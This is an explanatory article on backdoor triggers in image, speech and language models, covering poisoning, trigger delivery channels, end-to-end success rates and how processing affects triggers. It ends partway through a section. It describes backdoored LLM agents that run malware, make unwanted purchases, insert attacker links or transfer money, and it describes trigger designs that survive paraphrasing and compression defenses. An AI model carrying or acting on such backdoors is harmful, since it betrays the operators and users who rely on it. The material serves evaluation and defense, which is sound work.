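# When a backdoor trigger is usable by an attacker, and why the answer depends on the deployment

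## What a backdoor trigger is and why its usability matters

A backdoor is behavior that someone has planted in a machine-learning model and that appears only under a chosen condition. This condition, called the trigger, can be a phrase in a prompt, a sticker on a road sign, a particular voice, or an environmental condition such as rain. Without the trigger, the model works as its owner expects, so ordinary testing can easily miss the backdoor. Researchers have planted backdoors in image classifiers, audio systems and language models, and others have proposed many defenses to find or remove them.

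Many patterns will activate a backdoor in a laboratory, but fewer are useful to an attacker facing a particular deployed system, with its own cameras or text filters and its own users. This difference matters most when someone has to judge whether a defense has worked.

### How poisoning plants a backdoor

A common way to plant a backdoor is poisoning, in which the attacker adds altered examples to the model's training data. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) give the classic image example in *BadNets*. They started with 8,612 pictures of US traffic signs and a detector that sorts signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They copied some of the stop-sign pictures, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto each copy, and changed the copy's label from "stop" to "speed limit". Then they trained the detector on the original pictures and the altered copies together.

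The detector learned the ordinary task and the planted exception together. On clean pictures its average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor. It misclassified stop signs with the yellow square as speed limit signs 90.3% of the time. In a closely related version of the attack, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that activated only when the trigger was in the picture. A backdoor is dormant in roughly this sense, so a buyer who checks the detector on clean pictures never activates those neurons and sees a normal product.

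Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) did something similar to language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and scattered 250 poisoned documents through the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary prose, then the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then random gibberish. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The trained models wrote normally until the trigger appeared in a prompt, and then produced gibberish. Using 100 poisoned documents did not create a working backdoor. Anthropic, whose researchers worked on the study, suggests that an attacker could put the trigger on a website so that a model produces gibberish whenever it retrieves text from there.

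### Measuring a backdoor

To test a backdoor, an evaluator needs a trigger function T, a rule that adds the trigger to an ordinary input. If x is a picture of a stop sign, T(x) is the same picture with a yellow square on the sign. If x is a prompt, T(x) is the prompt with the trigger word at the end. Some trigger functions alter the whole input slightly. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for one that lays a faint pattern p over an entire image: T(x) = (1 − α)x + αp, where the small number α sets how strongly the pattern shows.

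Two measures describe the model. Here, f(x) is the model's answer to input x, and the target is the answer the attacker wants.

Clean accuracy = (untriggered inputs for which f(x) is correct) ÷ (all untriggered inputs)

Attack success rate = (triggered inputs for which f(T(x)) is the target) ÷ (all triggered inputs)

Take an invented test set of 20 sign pictures, with "speed limit" as the target.

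| True sign | Pictures | Correct without the sticker | "Speed limit" with the sticker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Warning | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Speed limit | 6 | 5 | left out |

The detector labels 18 of the 20 clean pictures correctly, so its clean accuracy is 90%. The evaluator excludes the six speed-limit signs from the attack success rate because "speed limit" is already their correct label. The detector labels 13 of the other 14 pictures "speed limit" when they carry the sticker, so the rate is 13/14, or about 93%. If the evaluator had included the six signs and the detector had labeled them all "speed limit", the rate would have been 19/20, or 95%, but the extra two points would have had nothing to do with the backdoor.

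The attack success rate also needs to be compared with the rate for a model that has no backdoor, because any model makes some mistakes in the attacker's favor. *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports this comparison for a model that judged whether movie reviews were positive or negative. The trigger was a sentence about watching a film with friends at a nearby cinema. With the sentence inserted, the backdoored model gave the target answer for 95.97% of reviews and a clean model did so for 6.21%, so almost all of the effect came from the backdoor.

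An attacker wants both numbers high because, as Khilar (2026) explains in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, the owner will notice if the backdoor ruins clean accuracy. According to *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026), a measurement study of backdoors in image classifiers, researchers still commonly evaluate attacks by both measures.

### What the standard test leaves out

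In the invented test, the evaluator put the sticker on all 14 pictures. Souly and colleagues appended their trigger to all 300 test prompts. Gu and colleagues used software to paste the yellow square onto signs, placing it with the sign coordinates in the dataset and scaling it to fit. This is a sensible way to find out whether a backdoor exists and how reliably it responds, but it skips the attacker's task of getting the trigger to the model. The attack success rate is therefore a conditional probability. It estimates how often the backdoor activates given that the complete trigger is already in the input.

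The backdoor's laboratory success rate is 93%, regardless of conditions on the road. Suppose an attacker puts a sticker on a real stop sign, but glare and distance leave it legible to the cameras of only half the passing cars. If the backdoor never activates on an illegible sticker, about 46% of the cars (half of 93%) misread the sign. If the attacker cannot reach the sign to place the sticker, no cars misread it.

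Gu and colleagues also tested a physical trigger. They stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector labeled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence. One photograph shows that the attack can work, but not how often it works across different angles, distances and weather. Later studies differ on how much effectiveness triggers lose outside the laboratory. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021), Li, Zhai and colleagues found that attacks trained with a fixed trigger become far less effective when the trigger's appearance or position changes between training and use. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), Wenger, Passanati and colleagues trained face-recognition models on photographs of people wearing the trigger objects, and most of those objects then worked more than 90% of the time. So the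 loss is avoidable, at least for an attacker who can prepare the training data this way. An evaluator who knows only the success rate for digitally pasted triggers cannot tell whether to expect this loss.

Part of the trouble is how researchers write their threat models, which state what the attacker wants, knows and can do. A threat model for a backdoor covers both planting and use, but researchers usually describe planting more carefully. Gu and colleagues let the attacker control the whole training process. Souly and colleagues allow the attacker to alter a fixed number of training examples. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020), the attacker tampers with the training code and never sees the data or the finished model. Researchers often say much less about use. In one of the scenarios that Abad and colleagues describe, a victim trains on a poisoned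 dataset from a public repository, and the attacker later activates the backdoor "by presenting the trigger at inference time", that is, while the model is in use. They don't explain how the attacker gets to present anything to the victim's model. Wenger and colleagues object to the same gap in work on digital image triggers, which assumes that the attacker can edit pictures inside the running system. They reasonably call this a "rather strong assumption", since someone with that much access to a car's software may not need a backdoor.

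Clean accuracy also doesn't show how often the trigger, or something close to it, turns up by chance if the test inputs contain no triggers. Yang and colleagues' backdoored model had a clean accuracy of 93.41%, practically the same as the clean model's 93.46%. Yet the fragment "I have watched this movie with my friends", which any reviewer might write, activated the backdoor 94% of the time. The attack did very well on both standard measures, but real users would soon have activated the backdoor by accident, which would probably have exposed it.

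Neither number measures how much effort the trigger takes to use. A sticker from any stationery shop and a pattern that must be computed separately for each picture could both have an attack success rate of 93%.

Some researchers measure more than this. In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues also tried triggers that looked similar to the real one and checked that the backdoor stayed dormant. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) counts false activations on 5,000 ordinary queries. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) also tests its backdoored models in a simulated ticket-processing system, where some of the triggers were less stable. These tests still start from inputs that the experimenters prepared.

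### Which triggers a defense has to cover

Suppose a developer repairs a suspect model and reports that no working trigger remains. An evaluator has to decide which triggers this claim covers, and neither of the two obvious readings is adequate.

On the narrow reading, the sentence covers only the trigger that the attacker trained into the model. Abad and colleagues show why this is not enough. They applied a published repair method to backdoored image classifiers, retraining each model with a clean network as its teacher. The original triggers' success rate fell to between 7% and 10%, about the rate expected from guessing. They then searched the repaired models for alternative triggers, patterns that the attacker never trained on but that activate the same backdoor. These succeeded 63% to 85% of the time, so a defender who had tested only the original trigger would have declared the models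 safe while the backdoor still worked.

The wide reading is too broad because it covers every pattern that anyone can find, including patterns that some attackers could not use. Abad and colleagues computed their alternative triggers separately for each image, in hundreds of small steps, with full access to the model's internals. In their main experiments, a pattern could shift each pixel by up to an eighth of the brightness range. An attacker who has a copy of the model and uploads image files to a service that runs it might manage that, but an attacker standing beside a road with a sticker could not. The triggers' success rate is therefore a serious finding about the upload service, but very little evidence about a system that could only be attacked from the roadside.

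Another reason to keep the two readings apart is that defenders and attackers need different things from a trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that searches language models for hidden triggers, and reports that the scanner recovers "working triggers". The paper also reports that part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In one small model, a single fragment of a five-part trigger did so about half the time. This helps defenders, because any string that activates the backdoor exposes the model, however odd the string looks and however it got into the prompt. An attacker needs a string that will reach the deployed model and bring some gain when it does. Both kinds of string can fairly be called "working", which is why a result about one gets mistaken for a result about the other.

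The evaluator needs a third reading, tied to a deployment scenario. The scenario includes the system in use, its inputs and the people who control them, its ordinary traffic, its checks, and what an attacker could gain from it. A trigger is viable if a given attacker could benefit from using it in that scenario. A defense then has to address the viable triggers, including any that the attacker never trained on.

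Viability turns on five matters:

- Someone has to present the trigger, either the attacker or an ordinary user who supplies it unknowingly, as when Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov make a model rate every review that mentions a certain name as positive.
- The trigger has to survive the journey into the model, which in a deployed service can include processing that distorts it and, as *Lilith* (2026) points out, filters that remove it once defenders know it.
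- If the model takes its input from a camera or a microphone, the trigger needs a physical form that works, and of the seven everyday objects that Wenger and colleagues tried on faces, earrings did much worse than the other six.
- The trigger has to be rare enough in ordinary traffic that chance activations do not give the backdoor away, but an attacker who relies on users to supply it cannot afford one that never occurs.
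- The attack has to be worth its cost, from planting the backdoor to delivering the trigger, when the attacker could spend the same effort on something simpler.

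## Who presents the trigger, and through what channel

An evaluator can start by identifying who presents the trigger, then ask what that party can change and how the change gets into the model's input. This route, called the delivery channel, can be a chat box, an inbox, a web page or a microphone.

An attacker-presented trigger is one the attacker puts into the input or the scene while the model is in use, such as a sticker on a stop sign. A victim-presented trigger is one ordinary users supply without the attacker being there, such as a director's name in a movie review.

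### Modified inputs and unmodified ones

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov divide triggers by whether someone has to modify the input when the model is used. Images with a pixel-pattern trigger don't occur in the model's ordinary work, because no camera produces the pattern by itself, so the attacker has to add it while the system is running. They treat physical triggers similarly, except that the attacker changes the scene rather than the digital file.

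In a semantic backdoor, some ordinary inputs already contain the trigger, which might be a combination of words or a car in a rare color. The attacker may add the trigger to other inputs to make enough training examples, but doesn't need access to the input after training. Triggered inputs must be rare among ordinary inputs, because the backdoor makes the model answer them incorrectly and clean accuracy would suffer if they were common.

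One movie-review backdoor used the name Ed Wood, a director known as the worst of all time, as its trigger. The backdoored model kept its 91% accuracy on ordinary reviews and labeled 98% of reviews containing the name as positive. A model without the backdoor labeled 53% of them as positive, so the backdoor added about 45 points. The writer of one real review activated the backdoor without any help from the attacker by complaining that even Ed Wood could have made a better film, and the model mislabeled the review.

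More recently, *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides backdoors by who supplies the trigger, into those "triggered by attacker" and those "triggered by user". In this account, attackers who plan to supply the trigger themselves choose a rare token so that nobody else activates the backdoor by accident. The harm then falls on the model's provider, who loses reputation or finds an AI agent doing something malicious. If users are to supply the trigger, attackers choose a common word such as "Trump", and people who ask about Donald Trump get slanted answers without knowing why.

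This second division affects who can defend the system. If the provider planted the backdoor, only the user has a reason to look for it, and the user usually can't inspect the model, which rules out defenses that need its weights. Wang, Zhang and colleagues designed their detector to need only the probability of each word the model produces, which many commercial services return.

Neither division is enough by itself. A film studio could post reviews mentioning Ed Wood, so an attacker can still present a trigger that occurs in unmodified inputs. A particular person's voice is a rare trigger, but the victim supplies it. It is safer to record the presenter, the channel and the attacker's powers separately for each deployment.

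### The attacker as a user

The most direct case is an attacker who can send the model prompts containing the trigger. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) call this an active attack in *BadAgent*. They tested it on agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a command line or a browser. One agent managed a Linux system. When a routine request about files contained the trigger, the agent downloaded and ran a malicious program. It did this for 85% to 100% of requests with the trigger, depending on the model and the fine-tuning method, and for none of the requests without it.

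The harm here falls on the operator, whose machines run the program. The attacker needs the operator to adopt the backdoored model and then needs permission to instruct it. Many deployments don't give outsiders that permission. If a company's agent takes commands only from its system administrators, for example, an outsider can't use this trigger without a stolen account, even if the backdoor works.

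The attacker also needs a lot of control over training. In their main experiments, Wang, Xue and colleagues poisoned half of the fine-tuning data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that this was a small number of examples, at most 500. Poisoning such a large share of the data is realistic for an attacker who publishes the finished model, but much less so for one who can only slip documents into someone else's training set.

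### Content that the system reads

An attacker who can't send instructions may still control something the system reads. In the passive attacks of Wang, Xue and colleagues, the trigger was an invisible button on a web page or a product listing in an online shop. The browsing agent clicked the button in 91% to 100% of triggered tests, and the shopping agent bought the product in 94% to 100%. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) gives another example, an agent that misbehaves when a directory contains a specific file.

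The agent's user now bears the loss, for example by paying for an unwanted product. The attacker needs a page that the agent will visit, but not an account with the agent. The success rates don't include the chance of such a visit, which for a shop listing probably depends on how high the product appears in the search results.

*Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* describes the whole route for a company assistant that reads incoming email and support tickets:

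1. The attacker publishes a backdoored language model, and a company builds its assistant on it.
2. The attacker sends the company a harmless-looking ticket with some sentences in a particular style, such as that of the Bible.
3. The assistant writes a normal summary or reply, but adds a line that directs readers to the attacker's website.
4. An employee forwards the text, or the company stores it as a template for later replies.

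Customers who have never dealt with the attacker can then receive the link from a company they trust. The attacker has used only a published model and a form anyone can fill in.

The researchers planted the backdoor using a general set of instructions, with no customer-service data, and then tested it on 200 support tickets. With fine-tuning, tickets in the Biblical style activated the backdoor 97% to 100% of the time across four models, compared with 1% to 2.5% for ordinary tickets. A legal style was much less selective. In LLaMA-3.1, it activated the backdoor 90% of the time, but the model also added the attacker's line to 73.5% of ordinary tickets, which the company would surely notice.

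Another version of the attack hides the backdoor in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each request. Using the Biblical style, it succeeded on 90% of tickets with GPT-4 but only 31.5% with the smaller Phi-4. This version works only if the company never sees its own assistant's system prompt.

The attacker doesn't have to know in advance who will adopt the model. But to use the trigger, the attacker has to find a company that adopted it, or send tickets to many companies in the hope that one of them did.

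Some content keeps affecting a system long after it arrives. In each round of work, an agent typically makes a plan, looks up stored material and calls a tool, then carries the results into the next round. In *BackdoorAgent*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted triggers at one of these stages and checked whether they persisted through later steps. In a GPT-based agent, triggers persisted in 44% of attacks on planning, 78% of attacks on memory and 60% of attacks on tools. So an attacker who gets a trigger into an agent's memory may not have to deliver it again for every request.

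Feng and colleagues inserted the triggers by wrapping parts of the agent in their own code, so the percentages they report assume an attacker who can already alter those parts. Whether an outsider can alter them depends on the deployment. Anyone can publish a page that a search tool might return, but it is much harder for an outsider to add a trigger to a memory that stores only documents from employees.

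### Ordinary users who supply the trigger unknowingly

When the victim presents the trigger, the attacker does not control the input. Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024) built two such backdoors for a shopping agent in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*. In one, a request for sneakers triggers the agent to search only for Adidas products. In the other, the backdoor is triggered when Adidas products appear in normal search results, and the agent picks one without considering whether another brand would suit the shopper better.

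In the second version, the trigger reaches the agent through a shop's pages, as the planted listing does in *BadAgent*. But no attacker has to plant it, because the shop already sells Adidas. Blocking suspicious sellers could stop the planted listing but would do nothing about the brand name, so an evaluator who records only that a trigger arrives "from the web" would miss this difference.

The trigger can also be a topic. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) studies attacks in which the attacker poisons a model's instruction data so that it gives certain outputs whenever a user raises a chosen topic. Everyone who asks about the topic supplies the trigger in their own words, so a filter has no fixed phrase to remove.

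Shoppers get worse products, competing sellers lose business, and readers get biased information. Yang, Bi and colleagues argue that this makes such backdoors more harmful to society than older ones, in which only the attacker knew the trigger and the main victim was the company running the model. That is plausible for a widely used agent, but the harm depends on how many people use it. The attacker has to control part of the training and get the model into use, but needs no access after that.

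The drawback is that the attacker can't choose when the backdoor activates or who the victim is. The attacker also can't stop it from activating once people begin to suspect it, so it matters whether the trigger is a common phrase or a rare one.

### A particular person's voice

Some victim-presented triggers are specific to one person. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in speech models that activate when a chosen person talks (*You Are the Trigger*). The person can say anything, and the attacker doesn't have to play a sound or alter a recording. The attacker does need some public recordings of the target and access to the model's fine-tuning.

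The researchers first taught the model to tell 251 speakers apart while it continued to transcribe speech. They then trained it on recordings of the target labeled with the attacker's text, mixed with correctly transcribed speech from other people. Two minutes of real speech from the target were enough when they added 18 minutes from a voice-cloning program. They tested the model only on real recordings, from sessions kept out of training.

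The main target was the actor Judi Dench, and the attacker's text was "I am hacked". The speech-recognition model Whisper-medium produced this text for 90.2% of Dench's clips, and another model, Parakeet, did so for 97.0%. For four other actors, the attack's success rate on Whisper-medium was only 50% to 68%, so the figures for Dench are a poor guide to how well the attack would work on an arbitrary target.

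Random speakers other than the target rarely activated the backdoor. The false positive rate was 1.7% in Whisper-medium and zero in Parakeet. People who sound like the target are a harder test, so Krčo and colleagues also used clips from the 16 speakers whose voices were closest to each target's. When Naomi Watts was the target, 10.9% of these clips activated the backdoor in Whisper-medium, and those that did came from 10 of the 16 speakers.

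Sometimes the false positives came from very few people, which an average rate can hide. In the larger version of Whisper, two speakers caused all 22 false activations among those with Dench's accent. If one of them worked in the same office as the target, the backdoor would keep activating and someone would probably investigate.

Two models that feed audio directly into a language model were much less selective. On FLEURS, a collection of speech unrelated to the training data, the smaller one produced the attacker's text for 26% of clips and the larger one for 19%. If real users' speech resembled that collection, ordinary use would expose the backdoor in either model almost immediately.

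The attack can harm the speaker or anyone who relies on the transcript. In another experiment, the speech model followed the target's words with an instruction to transfer $5,000. Whisper-medium did this for 93.2% of the target's clips. When AI agents with access to a simulated bank received some of these transcripts, they made the transfer in 48% to 82% of cases, depending on the agent. An attacker who wants money may need only one successful transfer. The transcript doesn't show that the voice was the trigger, but anyone who reads it before the agent acts will see the strange instruction.

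Telephone-quality audio reduced Whisper-medium's success rate for Dench to 53%, with very large differences between training runs. Further fine-tuning on clean speech reduced the rate to 2.3% or less for the two other targets tested. The target also has to talk to a system that runs the compromised model, which is a more basic obstacle. An attacker who wants to reach a particular chief executive must compromise a model that the executive's company uses, which may be harder than emailing the company.

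The same technique could also produce an attacker-presented trigger, if attackers trained the model on their own voices and then called the system themselves.

### The hardware that the model runs on

In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) made image classifiers that give different answers on different graphics processors. The attack exploits rounding. A processor rounds after each addition, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, which differs between processors. In one calculation whose exact answer is 1, an Nvidia A100 returned about 0.99999994 and an Nvidia H100 about 0.99999905.

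Such differences normally change nothing. The attacker makes them matter by choosing one image and adjusting the model until that image lies almost exactly on the boundary between two labels. The attacker then rearranges some of the model's calculations, or flips a few bits in its weights, until the rounding differences push the image to opposite sides of the boundary. If F(x; h) is the label that the model gives to image x on hardware h, the aim is

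F(x; h₁) ≠ F(x; h₂)

for the chosen image, with the model's other answers unchanged.

Möller and colleagues tested this attack on three image models and five Nvidia setups, with 100 attempts for each pair of setups. At standard 32-bit precision, average success rates ranged from 94% to 100%, excluding two setups that gave identical results on one model. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. In a harder test, the attack had to produce the wrong label on one setup and the right label on all the others, and it succeeded 64% to 99% of the time.

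The attack harms an operator who tests a model on one kind of processor and deploys it on another. If the operator investigates a mistake by rerunning the input on the development machine, the model gives the correct label. The attacker has to alter the model before deployment and know which processors the operator uses, but never touches the hardware.

The model misbehaves only when it runs on the target hardware and receives the chosen image. Möller and colleagues describe the hardware as the trigger, but the production hardware is always in place, so someone still has to present the image. Success fell as the researchers added target images, and the attack became ineffective with more than four. It also weakened quickly once they added noise larger than about a thousand of the smallest steps the number format can represent. At 32-bit precision, that is roughly 0.01% of a pixel's value,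 so a new photograph of the same object would almost certainly fail to trigger the misbehavior.

For most purposes, then, this backdoor is useful to an attacker who can submit an exact image file, and the hardware condition mainly helps it escape testing. It is also fragile, since one step of fine-tuning on clean data left at most 6% of the backdoors working. *AGENTQ* (2026) studies a related condition for language-model agents, where the backdoor depends on quantization, which compresses a model's weights to lower precision.

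### Recording the presenter and the channel

The table lists what an evaluator would enter for each case. "During use" excludes whatever the attacker did to plant the backdoor.

| Who or what presents the trigger | Delivery channel | What the attacker can alter during use | Must the attacker be present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker, as a user | Prompt, command or uploaded file | Everything in the attacker's own request | Yes |
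| The attacker, through content | Email, ticket, web page, shop listing or shared file | That content, but not the user's request | Only to place the content beforehand |
| An ordinary user | The user's own words, or results that the user's request brings back | Nothing | No |
| A particular person | Microphone or recording | Nothing | No |
| The operator's hardware, together with a chosen input | The processor, plus whatever route the input takes | The input, if the attacker submits it, but not the hardware | Only if nobody else would submit the input |

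## Whether a digital trigger reaches the model in working form

An attacker who uploads a photo or sends a support ticket rarely controls the exact input the model receives. The service may first shrink and compress the photo, or cut the ticket short and paste it into a longer prompt, and any of these steps can damage a trigger.

### Calculating end-to-end success

End-to-end success is the probability that one attempt to use the trigger works. It is the product of three conditional probabilities:

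End-to-end success = P(delivery) × P(survival | delivery) × P(activation | delivery and survival)

The vertical bar means "given". Delivery means the triggered input enters the system on its way to the model. Survival means the trigger is still intact after processing, and activation means the model then does what the attacker wants. The laboratory attack success rate estimates only the last of these probabilities.

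Suppose an online marketplace uses an image classifier to screen sellers' photos, and an attacker has planted a backdoor that approves banned goods when a photo contains a faint pattern. All the figures in this example are invented. In the laboratory, the pattern works 99% of the time. The attacker then uploads 1,000 photos. The marketplace sends 80% of them to the classifier and the rest to human reviewers. The pattern survives in 60% of the photos that go to the classifier, because the marketplace compresses the others too heavily. So 800 photos reach the classifier, 480 of them with the pattern intact, and the backdoor activates on about 475:

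0.80 × 0.60 × 0.99 ≈ 0.475

The attack succeeds less than half the time. Raising the pattern's survival rate to 90% would add almost 240 successes, while perfect activation would add only about 5.

The survival rate must be measured on photos that the classifier receives. If the marketplace barely compresses small files and sends them to human reviewers instead of the classifier, a rate measured on all uploads will be too high.

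The attacker can also try again. Three independent attempts would give an 86% chance of at least one success, but attempts often won't be independent, because compression that destroys the pattern in one copy of a photo will destroy it in the next copy too.

Some backdoors need more than one trigger to reach the model. *Chain-of-Trigger* (2025) describes an agent that misbehaves only if several triggers appear in a set order at different steps of a task. If one is missing, the agent goes back to normal behavior. If there were three triggers and each had an 80% chance of arriving once the earlier ones had, all three would arrive about 51% of the time.

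In practice it can be hard to separate survival from activation, because a damaged trigger sometimes still works. The formula then underestimates the attacker's chances, since it counts only intact triggers. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, avoid the problem by measuring success after processing. If g is everything the service does to an input before the model receives it, then

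Success after processing = (triggered inputs for which f(g(T(x))) is the target) ÷ (all triggered inputs)

As before, the evaluator leaves out inputs whose correct label is already the target. Multiplying the result by the delivery rate gives the end-to-end success rate, which counts any damaged triggers that still work.

### What processing does to image triggers

Resizing damages fine patterns most. Suppose an attacker adds a faint checkerboard to a gray area where every pixel has a brightness of 125, raising one pixel by 5 and lowering the next by 5. If the service halves the picture's width and height by averaging each two-by-two block, every new pixel has a brightness of (130 + 120 + 120 + 130) ÷ 4 = 125, and the trigger is gone. A solid sticker 20 pixels wide would still be there, but 10 pixels wide. Blurring also averages neighboring pixels, so it tends to damage the same patterns.

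JPEG compression describes each small block of pixels as a mixture of gradual and rapid changes in brightness, and stores the rapid changes less precisely because people hardly notice them. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (Li, Chen and Chen, 2026) points out that attackers often hide triggers in these rapid changes for the same reason.

*Checkerboard* (2026) tested a pattern much like the one above on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos. JPEG compression at quality settings from 50 to 85 cut the trigger's success rate to below 1%. A coarser version still worked at the milder settings.

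In *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) blurred test images, compressed them and added noise to them. They found that compression and noise could disable almost all invisible triggers, while a red flower inserted into pictures of dogs held up much better. Their JPEG quality settings ran from 1 to 30, far below the usual default of 75, so the results don't show how the triggers would do on an ordinary website.

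Li, Chen and Chen compressed both the training images and the test images. On CIFAR-10, one invisible trigger worked only 12.5% of the time, another 44%, and a third, which slightly warps the image, 78%. Some of this loss probably occurred during training, because compression had damaged the examples meant to teach the model the backdoor. An attacker who poisons a dataset needs the trigger to survive both on its way into the training data and on its way to the deployed model.

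Attackers can also design triggers that survive compression. Li, Chen and Chen made a trigger by controlling how much detail the compressor keeps in different parts of the image, so the pattern appears when the victim's ordinary software opens the file. It worked almost 100% of the time on CIFAR-10. On traffic signs, it still worked 89% to 96% of the time after another round of JPEG compression at the default quality, depending on the pattern. So an evaluator who finds that compression defeats one invisible trigger shouldn't assume it defeats all of them.

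Triggers that are visible objects are even harder to remove this way. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) planted an object-based trigger in models that control robots, and it worked at least 87% of the time even under strong compression or noise. *BadDet+* (2026) found that compression weakened a backdoor in object detectors mainly at settings that also harmed ordinary detection, which limits how much compression an operator can use against the trigger.

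### Triggers that move within an image

A trigger can also stay intact but move. In their 2020 experiments, Li, Zhai and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 pictures, which are 32 pixels wide, using a 3-by-3-pixel square in a fixed spot as the trigger. Moving the square by two or three pixels reduced its success rate from 100% to less than 50%. Darkening its gray pixels also weakened it sharply, but brightening them made no difference.

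These results suggested a defense that needs little computation. Flipping each picture from left to right before classification reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to about 1%, and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. Shrinking the picture by four pixels and placing it at random on a black background reduced the success rate about as much, but lowered clean accuracy by three to four points. Flipping did nothing against a symmetrical trigger, because it leaves the trigger unchanged.

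In the same paper, Li, Zhai and colleagues got around these defenses by randomly flipping and shrinking the poisoned pictures during training. The square then worked 100% of the time under all of them. The failure of fixed triggers in 2020 therefore depended on how the attacker had trained the backdoor and is not a general law.

*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that an image trigger stayed effective in the center, in each corner and at random positions, at four sizes from 15 to 30 pixels wide. This evidence is weaker if each model was tested with the same trigger position and size it was trained on. Even then, it suggests that an attacker can choose from many placements.

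### What processing does to text triggers

Before a language model reads text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A changed capital letter or a missing space can produce different tokens, so a trigger that depends on exact spelling is fragile. If the service removes unusual characters before splitting the text, a trigger made of them never reaches the model. A trigger based on a topic or writing style depends much less on particular tokens.

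Truncation can remove a trigger by cutting off text beyond a length limit. A service that keeps only the beginning of a long email would drop a trigger in the last line, while a chat service that keeps only the most recent messages would drop one in the first message. A short trigger that the attacker can repeat is more likely to survive truncation than one spread over a whole document.

An input's length can be the trigger. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) trained language models to misbehave when the input reached a certain length, with success rates close to 100%. Paraphrasing would not affect such a trigger unless it changed the length enough. But truncation could keep the input below that length, and a long system prompt could push ordinary requests past it.

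A service uses software called a chat template to combine the system prompt and the conversation with the user into one long text. According to *BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the template marks the start and end of each message, labels who is speaking, and normally puts the system prompt first. In the paper's tests, the prompt also contained several worked examples before the user's question. The first word a user types can therefore be hundreds of words into the text the model receives, and the user usually can't see what comes before it.

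Some services also have another model rewrite the input. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) describes a defense that translates text into German and back on the assumption that the trigger won't survive, which is reasonable for a rare string. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which deals with malicious instructions rather than planted backdoors, gives the same reason for paraphrasing: natural instructions keep their meaning, but the paraphraser is unlikely to reproduce an unreadable string exactly. It adds that paraphrasing requires an extra model call and can lose details from complicated prompts.

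An unusual trigger can survive paraphrasing. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which a large language model paraphrased a prompt but kept the emoji that served as the trigger, and the backdoor activated. One example doesn't establish how often triggers survive. Agents may also rewrite text several times in a single task, and a summary at any step could drop a trigger that an earlier step preserved.

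### Where a trigger sits in a prompt

Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, measured how much a trigger's position in the text matters. They fine-tuned a small language model to judge movie reviews, adding the phrase "tell me seriously" to 5% of the positive ones. Then they added the phrase to negative reviews and counted how often the model called them positive. They trained a separate model for each position of the phrase and tested every model on all of the positions.

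| Position in training | Used at the end | Used at the start | Used at a random position | Used after the tenth word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End | 99% | 68% | 35% | 42% |
| Start | 92% | 93% | 44% | 47% |
| Random | 70% | 69% | 64% | 67% |
| After the tenth word | 97% | 96% | 83% | 85% |

An evaluator who tested only the first model with the phrase at the end would report a 99% success rate. If the attacker couldn't control where the phrase landed, the rate could be as low as 35%. The same model's success rate was lower in every position on IMDB reviews, which are much longer. There the phrase worked 73% of the time at the end and 14% at a random position.

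Placing the phrase where it had appeared in training wasn't always best for the attacker. The model trained with the phrase after the tenth word responded more often when the phrase came at the start or the end, possibly because it interrupts the sentence less there.

Raghuram and colleagues also altered the trigger phrase. When they kept only "seriously", the first model's success rate fell from 99% to 21%. Replacing that word with "earnestly", "sincerely" or "solemnly" kept the success rate high. So truncating this trigger would weaken the attack more than a light paraphrase that swaps in a synonym.

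Most of these experiments used a model with only 80 million parameters, and later results for larger models are mixed. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) separated the two words of the trigger "James Bond" with other words. This weakened the backdoor in a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned only that trigger, but had less effect on models that had learned several similar triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that the trigger's position had very little effect in the backdoored models it tested, and that words the attacker hadn't trained on could also elicit harmful responses. The difference from the 2024 results could come from the models, the tasks or the way the attackers planted the backdoors. An evaluator can't resolve this from the literature and needs to test several positions in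 the actual prompt.

### When a weaker trigger helps the attacker

Processing often makes a trigger fainter without removing it. Most researchers had assumed that any difference in trigger strength between training and use hurts the attack. *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) tested this assumption with seven types of attack on four image datasets.

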